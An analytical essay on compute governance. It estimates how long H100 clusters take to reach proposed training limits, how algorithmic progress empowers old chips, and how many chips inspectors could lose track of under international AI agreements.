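Epoch AI measured the frontier lifespan of chip designs, which is the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was one of the ten largest by training compute when it was published. For five designs at least as new as the V100, released in 2017, the median lifespan was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

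With only five designs, the median is the lifespan of the middle one. Epoch AI also left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. Among chips since the V100, 95 percent of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or shorter. The rule removed two of the 14 designs in the data, presumably including the H100. Excluding designs this way biases the estimate downward, because longer-lived designs are more likely to still be in use at the time of the count. If both excluded designs outlast 3.9 years, the median for all seven will be between 3.9 and 4.5 years.

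Missing data could also make the lifespans look too short. Epoch AI identified the chips behind only 64 of 88 frontier models, though it found that only nine of the unknown cases could change the result. The delay between the end of training and publication makes the lifespans look a few weeks or months too long.

If Hopper follows the same pattern, its time at the frontier is nearly over. The first H100s shipped in autumn 2022, so a lifespan of 3.9 years would have ended in about August 2026, and one of 4.5 years would end in spring 2027.

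A chip design leaves the top ten because the largest training runs keep getting bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the largest runs become about 530 times bigger in 3.9 years. The old chips can still do any run they could do when new, but those runs no longer rank among the largest.

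Developers of smaller models do keep using old designs. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for all models it considers notable, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median fell to 2.1 years, mainly because the wider analysis included unpopular chips that developers soon dropped.

### What 100,000 chips can do in 100 days

The first section's formula for training time also gives the computation in a run, as chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds:

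*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *T*

For 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak for 100 days, this gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26

operations. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could raise the total.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which the 100,000 H100s would need 145 days to match. Developers have become secretive about training compute, so there has probably been a larger run since then that Epoch doesn't know of. If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest runs are now near 5 × 10^27 operations, which would take the same cluster almost four years.

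According to Epoch AI, a cluster of this size set the record for a single site in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. Five months later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. The largest site now has more than ten times the capacity that Colossus 1 had then.

The legal thresholds for training compute are below the frontier. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26, a figure also used in the revoked US executive order. Crossing either threshold is legal but brings duties such as reporting and risk assessment. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 among the early models known to have passed 10^25. Even 10,000 A100s could pass that threshold in 100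 days.

Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach each limit, again at 40 percent of their peak.

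| Operations | Where the number comes from | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Strictest proposed ban | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | EU threshold, another proposed ban | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10^26 | California threshold | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10^27 | Two proposed bans | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

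In 100 days, 10,000 H100s deliver 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU threshold but only 7 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. A group with that many chips couldn't match the largest known training run in any reasonable time using 2025 methods, though even 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed the compute limit in the strictest proposed ban within a month.

An owner can also train an open-weight model further, for instance to remove its safeguards or make it better at a particular kind of attack, which is easier than training a dangerous model from scratch. The strictest proposal therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on such post-training. A hundred H100s would reach that limit in 29 days.

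### If the chips are scattered

These times assume that the chips work as one cluster. The remaining chips may instead be spread across many buildings, and the slow connections between them would make training much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If Grok 4 represents the frontier, that is 5 × 10^23 operations, which would not break the strictest ban on training from scratch but is five times the post-training limit.

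The record may understate what a government could do. People who train models over the internet have little money and use whatever connections they can get, while a state could lay its own fiber between a few sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that decentralized training will lose little efficiency, so that its plans still work if decentralized training improves. Under that assumption, inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

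Splitting up a cluster exposes its owner to other risks of detection, for example by requiring more staff and network traffic. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that combining several detection methods would very probably expose such a secret operation. MIRI wants governments to adopt its draft agreement, so it has an interest in showing that the agreement has no such loophole.

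### Old chips and better methods

The times in the table will get shorter even if nobody makes another chip, because better model designs, training techniques and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the cost of developing a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year.

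At that rate, a fixed stock of chips can do after three years what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much computation at the start. If 3 to 9 percent of the chips fail each year, the multiple falls to between 20 and 25. Failures would have to remove two-thirds of the chips every year to cancel out threefold annual progress.

The methods behind Grok 4 date from mid-2025. If training has become three times more efficient each year since then, the owner of 10,000 H100s could train an equally good model in about ten months today. If that rate continues, it would take 100 days by the end of 2027. With only 1,000 H100s, it would take 100 days by early 2030.

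The threefold rate is uncertain, and small differences in it compound over time. Older estimates come from image recognition, where researchers have a long record of comparable results. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites one study that found a 97.7 percent drop in the computation needed to match an early image classifier between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold progress a year. Another study, covering 2012 to 2022, found that the requirement halved every nine months, which is 2.5-fold progress a year.

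| Yearly progress | Gain after 3 years | When 10,000 H100s could match Grok 4 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5 times | Mid-2030 |
| 2.5-fold | 16 times | Mid-2028 |
| 3-fold | 27 times | End of 2027 |

Evidence from the cost of running models points to a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to late 2025. For the best-value models, the price fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can sell access to, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

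That estimate is for inference, not training, but inference also matters to owners of old chips. If equally good answers take a third as much computation each year, an old server can do three times as much useful work as the year before. The rate also varies widely around the average. On one science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's own figures show the price of a fixed level of performance falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

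### Who pays for the progress

An isolated owner can't count on threefold progress, because much of it comes from experiments that take a lot of compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher named You says the big AI companies use a lot of their compute to find out which training recipes work. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says developers need such experiments before they commit to a long training run.

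Grok 4 may show what happens without the best training methods. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. According to Transformer, some people suspect it lacked improvements that other companies had made.

An owner with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between experiments and the final run. Using half for experiments halves the compute for the final run, a loss equal to seven and a half months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. That may be worthwhile if the experiments go well, but an owner of 10,000 H100s can't test ideas at the scale the leading companies can.

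Taking the results from others would require fewer resources. Some are in published papers, and others can be learned from open-weight models. A state could also hire researchers or steal code. Better training data is another source of progress, and an owner may be able to improve its data by collecting answers from a stronger model that somebody else trained. So an owner of old chips would probably benefit, after some delay, from most of the progress made elsewhere, as long as that progress continued.

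An agreement that restricts research on algorithms would keep a hidden stock of old chips from becoming more capable, and adding governed compute would leave that stock further behind. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, describes a deal under which the world's compute keeps growing while governments heavily restrict research on algorithms. In the discussion under the project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a defender of the plan argues that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't.

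The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra compute is "dry tinder". The rules would keep it away from the most dangerous research, but its owners could quickly redirect it if the rules collapsed. A stolen root key would be one way for the rules to collapse. The more chips of one generation the world had built under the plan, the more chips the thief could unlock. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of the plan could limit compute instead, and that this would be easier to enforce.

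Nobody seems to know how well a ban on research would work, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the question as one for future study. If a ban cut progress to 1.7-fold a year, a fixed stock of accelerators would become five times as effective in three years instead of 27 times, so even a partly effective ban would delay the 27-fold gain by several years.

### Why the largest developers get there first

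Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. The same improvements cause both effects, so those that make an old capability affordable for small developers also let the largest developers train more capable models.

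They write performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts money into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Hardware improvements raise *f*ₕ and algorithmic progress raises *f*ₐ. Since every developer benefits from both, the one that invests most stays ahead, and it will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. Smaller developers reach the same capability later.

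The owner of an ungoverned generation gets only part of this benefit. If it can't buy new chips, it gains from improvements in *f*ₐ but not in *f*ₕ. The largest developers also increase their spending each year. If their training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year, compared with threefold for the old chips.

In mid-2025, a 100-day training run on 100,000 H100s would have been 70 percent the size of Grok 4's. If training methods improve threefold a year, the same run in mid-2028 would equal about 19 Grok 4 runs done with 2025 methods. The largest developers would have reached that level in about August 2026 if they stayed on their trend of 15-fold yearly growth, so the owner of the old chips would be just under two years behind them. An owner with 10,000 H100s would be nearly three years behind.

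The gap widens by about seven months every year, because the old chips take a year to cover what the frontier covered in five months. If the largest training runs stop growing, the gap stays the same, and if the largest developers also reach the limit of what better models can usefully do, the old chips catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s and so have almost no room to improve.

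### Does it help that the old chips come second?

Being two years behind is a serious handicap in a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law, where the best model can take most of the rewards even if its lead is small. An owner who used ungoverned chips to compete with the leading AI companies, or to try to win an arms race, would probably fail.

Lagging behind the best models matters less when the harm depends on reaching a fixed level of capability. A model that can help somebody design a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a better model exists elsewhere. But the better model's developer may discover the danger two years early, giving governments time to prepare.

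How useful the time is depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them, but this works only for systems that somebody maintains. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may favor the attacker so greatly that even a superior model isn't enough for defense. Preparing for a new pathogen would also take physical measures, such as vaccines and protective equipment, which may take more than two years to produce and distribute.

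The warning also depends on the leading developers looking for dangerous capabilities and telling governments what they find. Pilz and colleagues recommend requiring both. If a company kept a discovery to itself, its two-year lead wouldn't give anyone else any warning.

The old chips would be most dangerous under strict limits, because large developers would no longer be the first to reach new capabilities. If all the governed developers obey a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations, an owner with 10,000 ungoverned H100s can pass them in a month. That owner would then be the first to reach whatever capabilities lie beyond the limit, and everyone else would have no stronger model for defense and no earlier discovery to serve as a warning.

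Under looser rules, a secret training run at 10^26 operations is less alarming if many models of that size already exist and nothing terrible has happened. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The secret model would still lack the tests and safeguards that the rules would require, and its owner may have chosen ungoverned chips to avoid them.

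### How many chips can go missing?

A ban on large training runs implies a number of chips that inspectors can afford to lose track of. Rearranging the formula gives

*N* = *C* / (*p* × *u* × *T*)

The table assumes a one-year training run on H100s at 40 percent of their peak. The last column shows how many chips could train an equally capable model after three years of threefold algorithmic progress.

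| Limit on training, in operations | H100s that reach it in a year | Fraction of all Hopper compute sold | H100s needed after three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.002% | 3 |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.02% | 29 |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 0.2% | 290 |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 1.7% | 2,900 |

Under a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.98 percent of Hopper chips to be sure that nobody could exceed the limit within a year. This worst case assumes that one owner has all the missing chips. But smugglers had moved far more than the missing 0.02 percent to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is about as much as xAI had at the time.

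The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten describe is meant to leave almost no room for hidden training. It would require monitoring for any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the proposal's training limit of 10^24 operations. Other proposals limit how fast a cluster can compute. One would ban clusters above 10^19 operations per second, and another would allow up to 10^20. At 16-bit peak speed, those limits are equivalent to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

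Detection is far less precise than enforcing the strictest of these rules would require. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners weren't hiding them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container.

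Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if the owner is actively hiding the site, although the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might be able to power the site without the public grid.

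Sales records give only a loose upper bound on the remaining share. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents and find that 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were all in one place, which is unlikely, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

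*Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits verification to uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months, to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. Running 1,000 to 10,000 H100s for 100 days amounts to between 3.5 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The cutoff is meant to rise as frontier training grows, and the paper suggests that a practical system might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. It acknowledges that frontier models could be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

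Koopmanschap and Barten instead expect the threshold to fall. As algorithms improve, fewer chips can produce the same dangerous capability, so the threshold has to come down to keep covering it. Smaller and smaller remnants of an old generation would then come within its scope, whereas a threshold that rose with the frontier would gradually exclude that generation.

A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before a deal (80 percent interval), if it began a year ahead, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently. At today's total of about 52 million H100-equivalents, the range would be roughly 50,000 to 730,000 H100-equivalents. The project's median was 1.5 million because its scenario has a much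 larger world stock by the time of the deal.

The Hopper generation now makes up about 9 percent of world compute, more than six times the top of that range. On the recent trend, its share would fall to 1.4 percent around the end of 2028 and 0.1 percent in late 2031. After that, losing track of the entire generation would add no more to a covert project's share than the AI Futures Project already expects such a project to get. But most of the chips would still work, enough for dozens of clusters of 100,000 H100s.

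Inspectors wouldn't need to find and destroy every chip in such a generation. If they know where the chips are and the owner cooperates, they can attach outside devices that monitor network traffic or power use, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as a possible retrofit for insecure chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors can shut down a known site if monitoring isn't reliable enough.
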